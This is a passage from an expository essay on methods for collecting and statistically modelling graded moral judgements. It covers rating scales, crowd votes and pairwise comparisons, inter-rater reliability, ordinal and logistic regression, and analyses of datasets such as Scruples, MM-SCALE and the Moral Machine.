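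As Domosławski points out, a binary theorist can compare acts in pairs to rank them from most to least right, but can't say how far apart they are. The ranking therefore can't distinguish a rescue that is right to degree 0.99 from one that is right to degree 0.6. These distances matter if a conscientious person should do as Peterson recommends and choose at random, with probabilities that match each act's degree of rightness. If the person should always choose the act that is most right, the ranking is enough.

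## How are graded moral judgements collected, and how reliable are they?

Researchers who want to know how much worse one act is than another have to decide what to ask people. They can ask people to rate an act on a scale, ask whether it is wrong and count how many say yes, ask which of two acts is worse, or ask how probable it is that an act is wrong.

### Four kinds of question

Rating scales are the most direct way to find out how bad people think an act is. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, participants rated 22 scenarios from 0 (not immoral at all) to 6 (extremely immoral). The 12 scenarios that the researchers had picked as immoral got a mean rating of 4.5, and on average 99% of participants rated them above zero. A yes-or-no question would have produced only the second figure. Ratings also require few participants, because even one person's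 answer is graded. However, raters must decide for themselves what a 4 means, and they may decide differently.

Votes are easier to give, because each judge only has to say "wrong" or "not wrong", but measuring the vote share precisely takes many judges. Suppose that exactly half of a large community would call an act wrong, and eight randomly chosen members vote. The chance of a 4–4 split is 27%, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 6–2 is 29%. With a hundred voters, the share would fall within ten points of 50% more than 95% of the time.

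In a pairwise comparison, the judge says which of two acts is worse. People can do this without agreeing on what the numbers on a scale mean, but their answers only put the acts in order, so both acts could be harmless. A unanimous vote could reflect either a large difference or a small but obvious one. If the twenty judges who rated white lies and meat-eating in the earlier example had compared the two, fifteen would have called the white lie worse, even though the mean ratings were equal. A thousand acts also make 499,500 possible pairs, so researchers can usually collect judgements on only a sample.

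Researchers can also ask judges for a probability. "How likely is it that this act is wrong?" is about the judge's own credence, while "What share of people would call it wrong?" is about the vote share. Researchers can't check a credence or pay judges for its accuracy, because no later event settles whether the act was wrong. They can do both for a forecast of the vote share, by polling people. But Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, say that it is difficult to get people to predict a whole distribution of judgements, and that pooling many people's answers instead can be prohibitively expensive.

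### Counting a forum's verdicts

Lourie and colleagues gathered votes cheaply from Reddit, a large discussion site. In one of its forums, people describe something they have done, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Commenters reply with a short code for one of five verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the other person is, everyone is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. The researchers wrote software that extracted 626,714 verdicts from comments on 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019.

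That is an average of about 19 verdicts per story, but the median is eight, so a few popular stories attracted a large part of the votes. The vote share for a typical story is about as rough as in the eight-voter example above.

The five verdicts don't translate directly into a vote on whether the author's act was wrong. In the 2,500 anecdotes the researchers set aside for developing models, 29.8% of verdicts blamed the author alone and 4.8% blamed everyone, so 34.6% found some fault with the author. Labelling an anecdote with only its most common verdict can hide how many commenters found fault with the author. If three commenters blame the author, three blame everyone and four blame the other person, the most common verdict blames the other person, although six of the ten commenters find some fault with the author.

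The codes are also open to interpretation. In one story, the author shuts the door on an insurance salesperson after saying "Sorry, not interested". All seven commenters used the code for "not the asshole", which the dataset records as a verdict that the salesperson was in the wrong. Some commenters may only have meant that the author did nothing wrong.

To make the votes more independent, the researchers counted only direct replies to a story. But people can still read existing comments before they post, unlike people filling in separate questionnaires. The extraction software also makes some mistakes. When the researchers checked 625 comments by hand, the software's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, averaged 92% across the five verdicts.

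Forum votes show how divided people are but not how much a wrong matters, so Lourie and colleagues added 10,000 pairs of actions. They took short descriptions of what the posters had done, mostly from the titles of their stories, and paired them at random. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then chose the less ethical action in each pair. Five workers judged each pair, and another five judged the pairs used to develop and test models. In one pair, all five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, though plenty of people would see nothing wrong with either.

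Each action appears in at most two pairs, which is too few to rank all the actions reliably. The researchers also vetted the workers with a statistical model that rates people's reliability by how well they agree with others. This helps weed out careless workers, but it could also exclude careful people with unusual moral views.

### Three ratings for each act

*MM-SCALE* has fewer judges per item but asks them for ratings. It takes everyday situations from an existing collection of moral judgements and illustrates them using image generators. Mechanical Turk workers saw an image with three to five short descriptions of actions that might take place in it. They rated each action from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable), and said whether the image, the text or both had influenced them most. Each action was rated by three workers, who were paid about $12 an hour. The first version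 of the dataset had 32,212 scenarios, and a later, cleaned version has 21,977.

Three ratings reveal little about how divided the public is over one act, but across thousands of acts they show how consistent the raters are. A common measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among ratings of the same item with the disagreement one would expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the items:

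alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree. It is 0 if two ratings of the same item differ as much, on average, as two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset, and negative if they differ more. For scales with meaningful gaps between the numbers, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. An ordinal version uses only the order of the ratings.

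The twenty invented judges' ratings show how much alpha depends on which items are in the dataset. All twenty gave the white lie a 2, while five gave meat-eating an 8 and fifteen gave it a 0. Suppose they also rate a murder, and all give it a 10.

| Acts in the dataset | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lie, eating meat | 12.6 | 12.3 | −0.03 |
| White lie, eating meat, murder | 8.4 | 37.1 | 0.77 |

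With two acts, the judges appear to agree no better than chance, although they are unanimous about the white lie. Adding the murder raises alpha to 0.77, but the judges are still just as divided over meat.

*MM-SCALE* reports an alpha of 0.74 for its acceptability ratings. By this measure, two ratings of the same scenario disagree about a quarter as much as two ratings picked at random. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. The figure is good evidence that the annotators broadly agreed about which acts were better. It doesn't show that they agreed about the hard cases, because a dataset with enough easy ones can reach 0.74 even if annotators disagree about the rest.

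Alpha describes the reliability of single ratings, and the mean of three ratings is more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.74 for one rating implies about 0.90 for the mean of three. The formula assumes that differences between raters are errors that cancel out, which is doubtful when people sincerely disagree about what is right.

Consistent ratings can still measure the wrong thing. In examples from the first version of the dataset, "Mark forces Catherine to stay and make him dinner" and bringing a flashlight in the dark are both rated 2. The developers explain the flashlight rating as a tension between caution and personal freedom, but people are unlikely to find carrying a flashlight as morally unacceptable as coercing someone. Some annotators may have been rating how sensible or appropriate the action seemed in the picture.

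### What happened to the disagreements

The first version of *MM-SCALE* excluded scenarios whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.2, about 4.8% of the data. With three whole-number ratings, this rule removes exactly the scenarios whose highest and lowest ratings differ by at least three points, such as 1, 2 and 4. Some of these spreads must come from carelessness or misreading, but others come from acts that people really disagree about, for which graded labels are most useful.

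The later version keeps the high-variance scenarios, and the average standard deviation of a scenario's ratings is 0.68. Both versions report an alpha of 0.74, although deleting high-variance scenarios normally raises alpha. The two versions also contain different sets of scenarios, so the matching figures don't show that deleting the high-variance ones made no difference.

The developers also used an AI model to check the annotators. When the model's rating differed from an annotator's by at least one point, the annotator had to confirm or change their rating. This happened for 5,284 scenarios, or 24.0% of the later version, and annotators changed their ratings in 366 cases. Leaving out the reconfirmed scenarios changed the main score, which measures how well models rank the actions, by less than 0.01.

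So few changes can't have altered the dataset much overall. But the check was one-sided, because it covered only ratings that differed from the model's and missed careless ratings that happened to match. Checking a random quarter of the ratings would have caught errors whether or not they matched the model's ratings.

The model may have had more influence on which acts entered the dataset. When its rating was close to the annotator's, the annotator was invited to write a new scenario for the same image. The developers didn't repeat the process with a different model, and they say they can't rule out that the choice of model affected which scenarios annotators added.

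Low agreement is common when people judge acceptability. In *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), 57 students, activists and researchers judged YouTube comments about controversies involving six celebrities. About six people judged each comment. Alpha was 0.501 for whether a comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or was neutral, but only 0.222 for how unacceptable it was on a scale from 1 to 4. Since the same people judged the same comments, this suggests that they agreed more about a comment's stance than about its acceptability. The gap between 0.222 and the 0.74 of *MM-SCALE* is harder to interpret, because comments on a handful of news videos probably cover a narrower range than everyday acts from gratitude to coercion, and a narrower range lowers alpha.

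### "Wrong", "impermissible" and "bad"

*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of moral psychology research, describes an experiment on the trolley dilemma. A runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to another track, where it will kill one. Of the participants asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. Other participants read that the person had switched the train, and 49% of them called it morally wrong. If "morally wrong" simply meant "not permissible", that figure should have been about 35%.

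One group judged an act that had yet to happen and the other a completed act, so the groups differed in more than wording. But their explanations also differed. People mostly explained verdicts about permissibility by the good or bad consequences, while they more often explained verdicts about wrongness by moral rules and what the person was thinking.

Some moral words are also a poor fit for a scale. In a billion-word corpus of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times as often in phrases that imply degrees, such as "how bad" or "pretty bad", as in phrases that don't. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. "How permissible was the theft?" is an odd question, and someone who has to answer it on a scale from 1 to 7 may well answer a different question instead.

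This could be why several studies have found almost no difference between ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle suggests that using rating scales and asking about acts already done may each have hidden a difference. The evidence is mixed. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a study that tested a set of moral dilemmas, cites earlier work in which people judged transgressions more severely when the question used "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it used "forbidden" or "blameworthy". It also cites findings that people respond differently to "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?"

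Even the words "bad" and "wrong" can produce different ratings. Malle reports a study in which people judged a theft of clothes worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Ratings of how bad the theft was depended on how close the thief was to them, but ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. A researcher who merges datasets therefore needs to check which question the annotators answered. Scruples contains verdicts on who was in the wrong and paired comparisons of which action was less ethical, while *MM-SCALE* contains ratings of how acceptable an action was. These three kinds of label measure different things, even if the researcher converts them all to a scale from 0 to 1.

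### How people use a scale

Two people can also give the same rating and mean different things by it. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* argues that ratings on labelled scales have only relative meaning. A dog may be big for a house pet but not for a mammal. Similarly, someone thinking only of pranks may give a cruel one the top rating, while someone thinking of war crimes may save the top rating for genocide and rate a lesser war crime lower. The prank would then score higher than the lesser war crime, though hardly anyone who compared the two would call the prank worse.

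Raters can use the same scale differently, which is a serious problem for datasets in which different people rate different acts. One remedy is to give every rater the same few reference acts, so that a 2 and a 9 mean roughly the same thing to all of them. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because each rater sees both acts.

*Scale effects in moral relevance assessment* reports experiments in which changing the scale altered people's expressed judgements qualitatively, rather than just stretching or squeezing the numbers. The paper tests and rejects several explanations based on trivial measurement distortion. It concludes that people construct such judgements on the spot, and that their answers don't necessarily reflect stable moral commitments. Peterson's surveys also suggest this, since people were about twice as likely to give a gradualist answer when they chose from a list as when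 they wrote their own.

The midpoint of a scale is also ambiguous. On a five-point scale, a 3 could come from someone who thinks the act is neutral, sees strong reasons on both sides, or has no idea. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* used a six-point scale, which has no midpoint, to make participants take a clear stance. But such a scale makes people who are neutral look as though they lean one way.

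Reducing a graded scale to two categories sometimes changes the results little. *Moral parochialism misunderstood* responds to critics who doubted that moral judgement is graded and wanted a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong". The dispute was about whether people judge wrongs less harshly when they are remote, for example long ago or far away. When the researchers collapsed their five-point ratings into two categories and reran the analysis, the effect was still clear across the seven societies taken together, but it was no longer supported in one of them.

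### When AI models do the rating

Ratings from language models cost much less than ratings from people, but the choice of scale affects them too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve graduate students with six models on 150 items from six benchmarks, including MoralChoice, which contains moral scenarios. Each rater scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100.

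The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater consistently scores higher than the other, even if both put the items in the same order. These are the coefficients for the students' mean scores and the models' mean scores:

| Scale | All six benchmarks | MoralChoice |
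|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.891 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.843 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.857 |

Agreement was highest on the shortest scale, 0–5. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so this wasn't because a shorter scale hides small differences. But the differences in agreement between scales are modest, and the moral result comes from only 25 items. The best scale also varied by task: 0–100 did best for judging whether sentences have similar meanings, and 0–10 for judging answers to open-ended questions. The study therefore supports testing a scale before using it more strongly than it supports always choosing 0–5.

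For the panel of twelve students, agreement on MoralChoice was very high, at 0.949 for ratings on the 0–5 scale. Averaging smooths out individual differences, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate of about 0.61 for a single student. Labels from one similar rater would therefore be much less reliable than the panel's.

### Who the judges are

Raters can agree closely and still be unrepresentative, because people with similar backgrounds may share judgements that differ from other people's. Clausen and colleagues note that Reddit users are a biased sample, mostly young men in North America, and that crowdworkers are often younger, liberal and North American. The annotators for *MM-SCALE* all came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

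These skews spread because researchers reuse one another's data. Clausen and colleagues traced most of the 45 datasets in their survey back to three: ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. All three draw mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers. A model that does well on several of these datasets may therefore be matching the judgements of much the same group of people.

Large social surveys often use random samples and record who the respondents are, so Clausen and colleagues prefer them for comparing models with people. Surveys have their own bias, though, because people may give more respectable answers to an interviewer, in person or by phone, than they would anonymously online.

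Balancing a sample by age and gender may not balance its moral views. Lo and colleagues gave their annotators a questionnaire about moral values and used the answers to sort them into two groups. The smaller group, 16 of the 57 people, put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the annotators' moral values and their age or gender.

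Both groups gave the YouTube comments the same average unacceptability, 2.03 out of 4, but they differed on particular controversies. The smaller group was harsher on comments about the television host Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient on comments about the singer Lizzo (2.59 against 2.72). The differences are small, and with so few people some may be due to chance. Still, they show how two groups can give the same average rating but label individual items differently.

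A larger or more balanced sample doesn't help if the judges lack the concept the researchers want to measure. Clausen and colleagues think the crowdworkers' examples they looked at in ETHICS reflect common sense, personal preference and etiquette more than judgements derived from deontology or any other moral theory. Hiring ten times as many workers would show more precisely what lay people think deontology is, but not what it actually implies.

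Graded labels face the same difficulty. A crowdworker rating how wrong it was for Hurka's doctor to kill one person to save five has to decide in a few seconds how much the survivors count. Researchers can ask lay people simpler questions, such as which of two acts is worse, how much blame someone deserves or how sure they are, and leave the theoretical interpretation to specialists. Asking "How wrong is this?" and "How sure are you?" separately takes a little longer but distinguishes seriousness from credence.

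## How is a regression fitted to graded moral judgements?

Researchers who have collected graded judgements usually want to know which features of an act make people judge it more harshly, or how people would judge acts that nobody has rated. A regression can help with both. It is a formula that predicts a judgement from an act's features. Each feature has a coefficient, the amount the feature adds to the prediction.

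### Ratings as measurements

In a dataset that Cushman and colleagues published in 2006, 331 people rated how permissible it was to cause harm in 30 scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scenarios differed in whether the harm came from an action or an omission, whether the person intended it or merely foresaw it, and whether it involved physical contact. A linear regression on the scenarios' mean ratings would be

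mean rating = *a* + *b*₁ × action + *b*₂ × intention + *b*₃ × contact + error,

where each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. Software chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If *b*₂ were −0.7, intended harms would get ratings 0.7 points lower than otherwise similar harms that were merely foreseen.

Analysis of variance, a common way to compare groups, is a special case of regression. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) applies it to language models' ratings of ten acts. For each act, it compares the mean ratings under twenty roles and calculates how much of the variation comes from differences between the roles.

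These methods, like averaging, assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced. *Monsters and Mixtures*, a set of worked examples in statistics that uses the Cushman data, points out that they may not be. People may need a much stronger reason to choose the end of a scale than to move from 4 to 5. A linear formula can also predict impossible ratings, such as 7.6 on a seven-point scale.

### Cutting a hidden scale

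Ordinal regression uses the order of the answers without assuming that they are equally spaced. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain several versions in a tutorial for psychologists, and recommend the cumulative model for most rating scales. In a cumulative model of wrongness, each judge's sense of how wrong an act is corresponds to a point *W* on a continuous scale that researchers can't observe. Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, divide this scale into five categories. A judge answers 1 if *W* is below τ₁, 2 if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, and so on up to 5 if it is above τ₄.

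The features of the act enter through a regression on the hidden scale:

*W* = η + ε, where η = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here η is the part that the features predict, and ε is the variation from judge to judge, which researchers usually assume follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A judge answers *k* or lower exactly when η + ε is at most τ*ₖ*, which means that ε is at most τ*ₖ* − η. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, then

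P(rating ≤ *k*) = Φ(τ*ₖ* − η),

and subtracting the probability of a lower answer gives

P(rating = *k*) = Φ(τ*ₖ* − η) − Φ(τ*ₖ*₋₁ − η).

The lowest category has no threshold below it and the highest has none above it, so τ₀ is minus infinity and τ₅ is plus infinity. Fitting the model means finding thresholds and coefficients that make the observed ratings probable. The hidden scale has no natural zero or unit, so the formula for η has no constant and the standard deviation is fixed at 1. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore a shift of half a standard deviation of the disagreement between judges.

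Bürkner and Vuorre's main example is a 2006 US survey that asked 829 people whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The possible answers were "definitely not", "probably not", "probably" and "definitely". One can estimate the thresholds by hand for the 272 people with moderate religious beliefs. Of these people, 25 (9.2%) answered "definitely not", so the first threshold is −1.33, the point below which 9.2% of a standard normal distribution lies. The same method puts the other two at −0.70 and 0.64. If opinions follow a bell curve, then the answers are far from equally spaced, since "probably" covers 1.34 units of the hidden scale and "probably not" only 0.63.

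Bürkner and Vuorre estimated from everyone's answers that people with liberal religious beliefs were 0.31 standard deviations more favourable to funding than moderates, and that fundamentalists were 0.24 less favourable. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right, runs from 0.13 to 0.50 for liberals and from −0.43 to −0.06 for fundamentalists.

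### When average ratings mislead

Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and two acts both have a hidden mean of 0. Judges mostly agree about one, with a standard deviation of 1, and disagree more about the other, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| Standard deviation 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

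Both acts have an average rating of exactly 3.0, so a linear regression on the averages would treat them as identical, though more than three times as many judges give the second act the top rating. At least the averages are right that neither act has a higher hidden mean. That stops being true when the acts are not in the middle of the scale. Here are four acts with the same thresholds:

| Act | Hidden mean | Standard deviation | Average rating |
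|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 3.93 |
| B | 1.00 | 2 | 3.67 |
| C | 1.20 | 2 | 3.79 |
| D | 1.43 | 2 | 3.93 |

A and B have the same hidden mean but different averages, while A and D have the same average despite different hidden means. C has a higher hidden mean than A but a lower average. These mismatches arise because the scale stops at 5. When judges' views are more spread out, some give lower ratings, but those who think the act is worse than a 5 still have to give it a 5, so the average falls.

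Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrated all three errors, which they call false alarms, misses and inversions. They also found that averaging several ratings, a common precaution, doesn't fix the problem. They looked at articles mentioning Likert scales (ordered answers, such as degrees of agreement) in three leading psychology journals. Every one that analysed ordinal data treated it as metric, meaning as measurements with equal spacing.

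It is less clear how often this leads to wrong conclusions. In *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, Matti Vuorre compares the online ratings of two films. One film is 0.14 standard deviations ahead in a standard test but 0.20 behind in an ordinal model. Vuorre says that he cherry-picked the example and that nobody knows how common such reversals are. Jones (2021) notes that linear regression often loses little when a scale has at least five points, though he also cites the recent warnings.

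The simple method does fairly well on the stem-cell survey. The average answers, coded from 1 to 4, are 2.71 for fundamentalists, 2.93 for moderates and 3.16 for liberals, the same order as in the ordinal model. But the averages don't show that liberals were more divided. Liberals answered "definitely" far more often than moderates (42% against 26%) and "definitely not" nearly as often (8% against 9%). When Bürkner and Vuorre let the standard deviation differ between groups, they estimated it at 1.26 for liberals, and the gap between liberals and moderates grew from 0.31 to 0.41. This version fitted the data better, but by less than the standard error of the difference.

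Moral ratings seem more prone to these errors than most opinion data, because disagreement varies so much from act to act and many acts are rated near the end of the scale. An ordinal model is worth fitting, at least as a check.

Ordinal models are weakened by their assumption of a bell curve. A single bell curve poorly describes judges who fall into two camps, such as the invented judges who split over eating meat. When the average and the hidden mean conflict, the hidden mean also depends on a guess about how far beyond the last threshold the harshest judges are. In the comments on his blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), Kruschke agrees that the hidden mean isn't the only guide to a film's quality, since the spread is informative too. This also applies to judgements of acts, so researchers should report both the hidden mean and the spread.

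### Votes

Many datasets contain only votes for "wrong" or "not wrong". Linear regression is a poor fit for vote shares because it can predict shares below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the log-odds. If *p* is the vote share, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Logistic regression is an ordinal model with a single threshold and a slightly different bell curve. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of a "wrong" vote by about 2.7, which raises a vote share of 50% to 73% but a share of 90% only to 96%. The standard fitting method minimises the cross-entropy between the predictions and the votes, so an act with 200 votes has more influence than one with eight.

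The log-odds reflect how far an act is from the judges' cutoff for "wrong", relative to how much the judges disagree. Like vote shares, they don't measure seriousness. All twenty invented judges condemned both the white lie and the murder, so both acts have infinite log-odds.

### Harsh and lenient judges

When different people judge different acts, an act may look bad only because it happened to get harsh judges. Researchers can correct for this by giving each judge *j* an adjustment *uⱼ*, called a varying intercept:

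*W* = η + *uⱼ* + ε.

The adjustments follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and the software estimates its standard deviation from the data. Using this shared distribution pulls the estimates for judges with few ratings towards the average. Suppose an act has an η of 0.5 and the top threshold is 1.5. A typical judge, with an adjustment of 0, gives the top rating 16% of the time. A harsh judge with an adjustment of 1 gives it 50% of the time, and a lenient judge with an adjustment of −1 gives it 2% of the time.

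Scenarios can have varying intercepts too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a survey in which 132 people chose whether to break a moral rule, such as "Do your duty", in 20 scenarios that came in several variants. Its logistic regression models the log-odds of breaking the rule as the sum of a constant, an effect of the variant, an adjustment for the person and one for the scenario. These adjustments make the estimated effect of a variant less likely to reflect which people or scenarios were sampled.

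A regression can let effects vary as well as intercepts. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) fits ordinal models to ratings of moral acceptability from 1 to 7, with an intercept for each dilemma. It compares models using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Letting the effect of repeating a dilemma vary between dilemmas lowered the criterion from 38,759 to 38,653. Giving each repetition its own intercept instead left it almost unchanged, at 38,761.

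A varying intercept assumes that a harsh judge is equally harsh about everything. It doesn't account for judges who use only the ends of the scale, or for groups like the two that Lo and colleagues found, whose average ratings were the same but who differed about particular celebrities. It also requires overlap in what the judges rate. If one judge rates only thefts and another rates only lies, the ratings alone can't determine whether the first judge is harsher or thefts are worse.

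### From comparisons to scores

In a pairwise model, each act has a score *s*, and the probability that a judge calls act A worse than act B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A is worse than B) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which the acts are the features. Fifteen of the twenty invented judges would call the white lie worse than eating meat, which gives odds of 3 to 1 and a difference in scores of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the judges also split 15 to 5 that tax evasion is worse than the white lie, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, that a judge will call tax evasion worse than eating meat. If only 60% did, a single score per act would not be enough to describe their judgements.

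Adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scores don't show where "wrong" begins. If the judges are unanimous about a pair, the score difference that best fits that pair alone is infinite.

A neural network can learn to compute such scores from text and so score acts that nobody has compared. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, trained networks this way on the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS dataset. Crowdworkers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked the two by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. Other workers ranked each pair again, and the researchers discarded pairs with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000.

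If *s*₁ is the more pleasant scenario and *U* is the network's score, the penalty for a pair is

−ln σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)).

This is the cross-entropy of the pairwise model. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the right scenario scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. *MM-SCALE* uses a related loss that ranks a whole list of actions at once. Hendrycks and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical ratings because utilities have no natural zero or unit, and because workers would struggle to separate similar scenarios on a coarse scale.

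The best network, ALBERT-xxlarge, ordered 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, and 67.4% of a set chosen to be hard. Guessing would get 50%. But the scores could be absurd. Another network, RoBERTa-large, gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. Networks have improved a great deal since 2020, but one problem lies in the method. Because the contested pairs were removed, every remaining pair has a clear winner, and the penalty keeps falling as the difference in scores grows. The size of a difference therefore depends partly on how long and how flexibly the network trained, and doesn't measure how much better people think one scenario is. The scores also measure pleasantness, which is not the same as rightness, since a theft may be very pleasant for the thief.

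### Can binary labels yield intensity?

Graded labels are expensive to collect, so Zhao, Liu and Yu (*From Polarity to Intensity*, 2022) tried to derive moral intensity from texts labelled only "moral" or "immoral". Their system, MORALSCORE, used about 24,000 pairs of an action and its consequence, taken from a collection of short stories. Its scores range from very immoral (low) to very moral (high).

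The system represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, and looks for directions in this space, such as "thoughtful" or "bloodthirsty", along which the moral and immoral texts differ most. It gives each text a first score based on its position along these directions. It then sorts the texts into seven groups by first score and compares each new text with ten from each group, giving priority to texts on similar subjects. A text that does well in a comparison gets a reward, which is larger if the other text came from a group with a high proportion of moral texts. The average reward is the text's new score. Finally, the system fits a logistic regression to predict the binary labels and uses its weights to combine the action's score with the consequence's.

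The comparison has two versions. One measures the distance between the texts along a "moral" direction in a language model's representation of sentences. The other uses a model that Lourie and colleagues trained to predict which of two acts people consider more ethical, so it relies indirectly on human comparisons as well as binary labels.

To test the system, Zhao and colleagues had five people rank 100 texts by moral intensity and kept the three rankings that agreed best. To compare two rankings, they averaged the number of places by which each text's position differed.

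| Ranking | All texts | Moral texts | Immoral texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORALSCORE, distance version | 17.4 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| MORALSCORE, probability version | 18.5 | 18.2 | 12.9 |
| Three simpler methods | 30.8–38.0 | 15.9–18.0 | 14.0–16.4 |
| People | 12.1 | 10.6 | 8.5 |

On all the texts together, the simpler methods that MORALSCORE appears to beat by a wide margin did little better than chance, or worse. A random order of 100 texts would be off by about 33 places on average. If half of the texts were moral and people ranked all of these above the immoral ones, sorting the texts perfectly by their binary labels and then shuffling each half would give an average error of about 16.7 places, slightly better than either version of MORALSCORE.

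Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from telling moral texts from immoral ones, which the binary labels already do. Within the moral texts and within the immoral texts, the distance version does about as well as the simpler methods. The best sign that the system detects degrees is the probability version's 12.9 on immoral texts, but that version used human comparisons.

### What a simple model misses

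The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people chose which of two groups a driverless car would kill. It collected roughly forty million decisions from more than 200 countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

The first model was a pairwise model in which each side's score is a sum. Each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, adds a fixed weight. The side loses points if its pedestrians are crossing illegally or if the car would have to swerve to save them. With only 22 weights, this model predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly. A neural network with over 3,000 parameters did worse with little data but reached 76.8% with enough data.

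The network must have picked up patterns that the simple model lacked, but it is hard to read them off thousands of parameters. The usual way to improve a simple model is to look at its biggest errors. With millions of different dilemmas, many of the biggest errors are flukes in the data, because

average squared error against the data = average squared error against the true pattern + variance of the noise.

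In the dilemma with the biggest prediction error, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% figure is probably a mistake of some kind. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the dilemmas where the simple model differed most from the network, which smooths out noise by averaging over many similar cases.

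These dilemmas fell into recognisable groups. In one group, the car could carry on and kill a person crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In the most extreme case, the simple model predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person, the network predicted 27%, and 30% did. The simple model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference between a person and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, refitted the model and repeated the process. After four rounds, the model's accuracy was 76.8%, the same as the network's. A more automatic method, which started with 1,562 features and combinations and removed the unimportant ones, never exceeded 75.9%.

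The overall gain is only 1.2 percentage points because the simple model's mistakes were concentrated in particular dilemmas. The final model also has more than 200 weights, which is a lot for a model meant to be readable. But the process did produce specific hypotheses, and the researchers tested three of them in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants.

One was that people don't extend the rule favouring humans to criminals. Participants saved a criminal over a dog in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the traffic situation, and saved other people over a dog in 79% to 91%. Another concerned blame for crossing illegally. In the original data, 66% of participants saved a girl who was crossing illegally in the car's path over an old woman, but only 53% did when each had a woman beside her. A sum of fixed weights can't produce this, since the two added women cancel out. Agrawal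 and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who cross illegally, but not adults. They report that three of their four predicted differences were significant in the new experiment. However, their supplementary results list the differences in the opposite direction, with 70% saving the girl with the added women and 65% without them. That may be a labelling mistake, but the figures as printed don't confirm the effect.

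### What a coefficient shows

Each weight in such a model describes what a feature adds once the model has accounted for the other features, so it can change a lot when researchers add or remove one. The weights therefore can't be read as the values that people place on different lives. In the final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, yet participants in the Moral Machine saved a man over a dog in 66% to 85% of cases. In the model, the preference for the man comes mostly from a separate rule about humans and animals. The automatic method, which had no such rule, gave the man 0.692 and the dog 0.152.

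Coefficients also depend on who is judging. The final model gives a criminal a lower weight than a dog (−0.093 against 0.333). In the Moral Machine data, participants saved the criminal over the dog only 37% to 56% of the time. Participants in the new experiment, recruited through Mechanical Turk, saved the criminal in a clear majority of cases.

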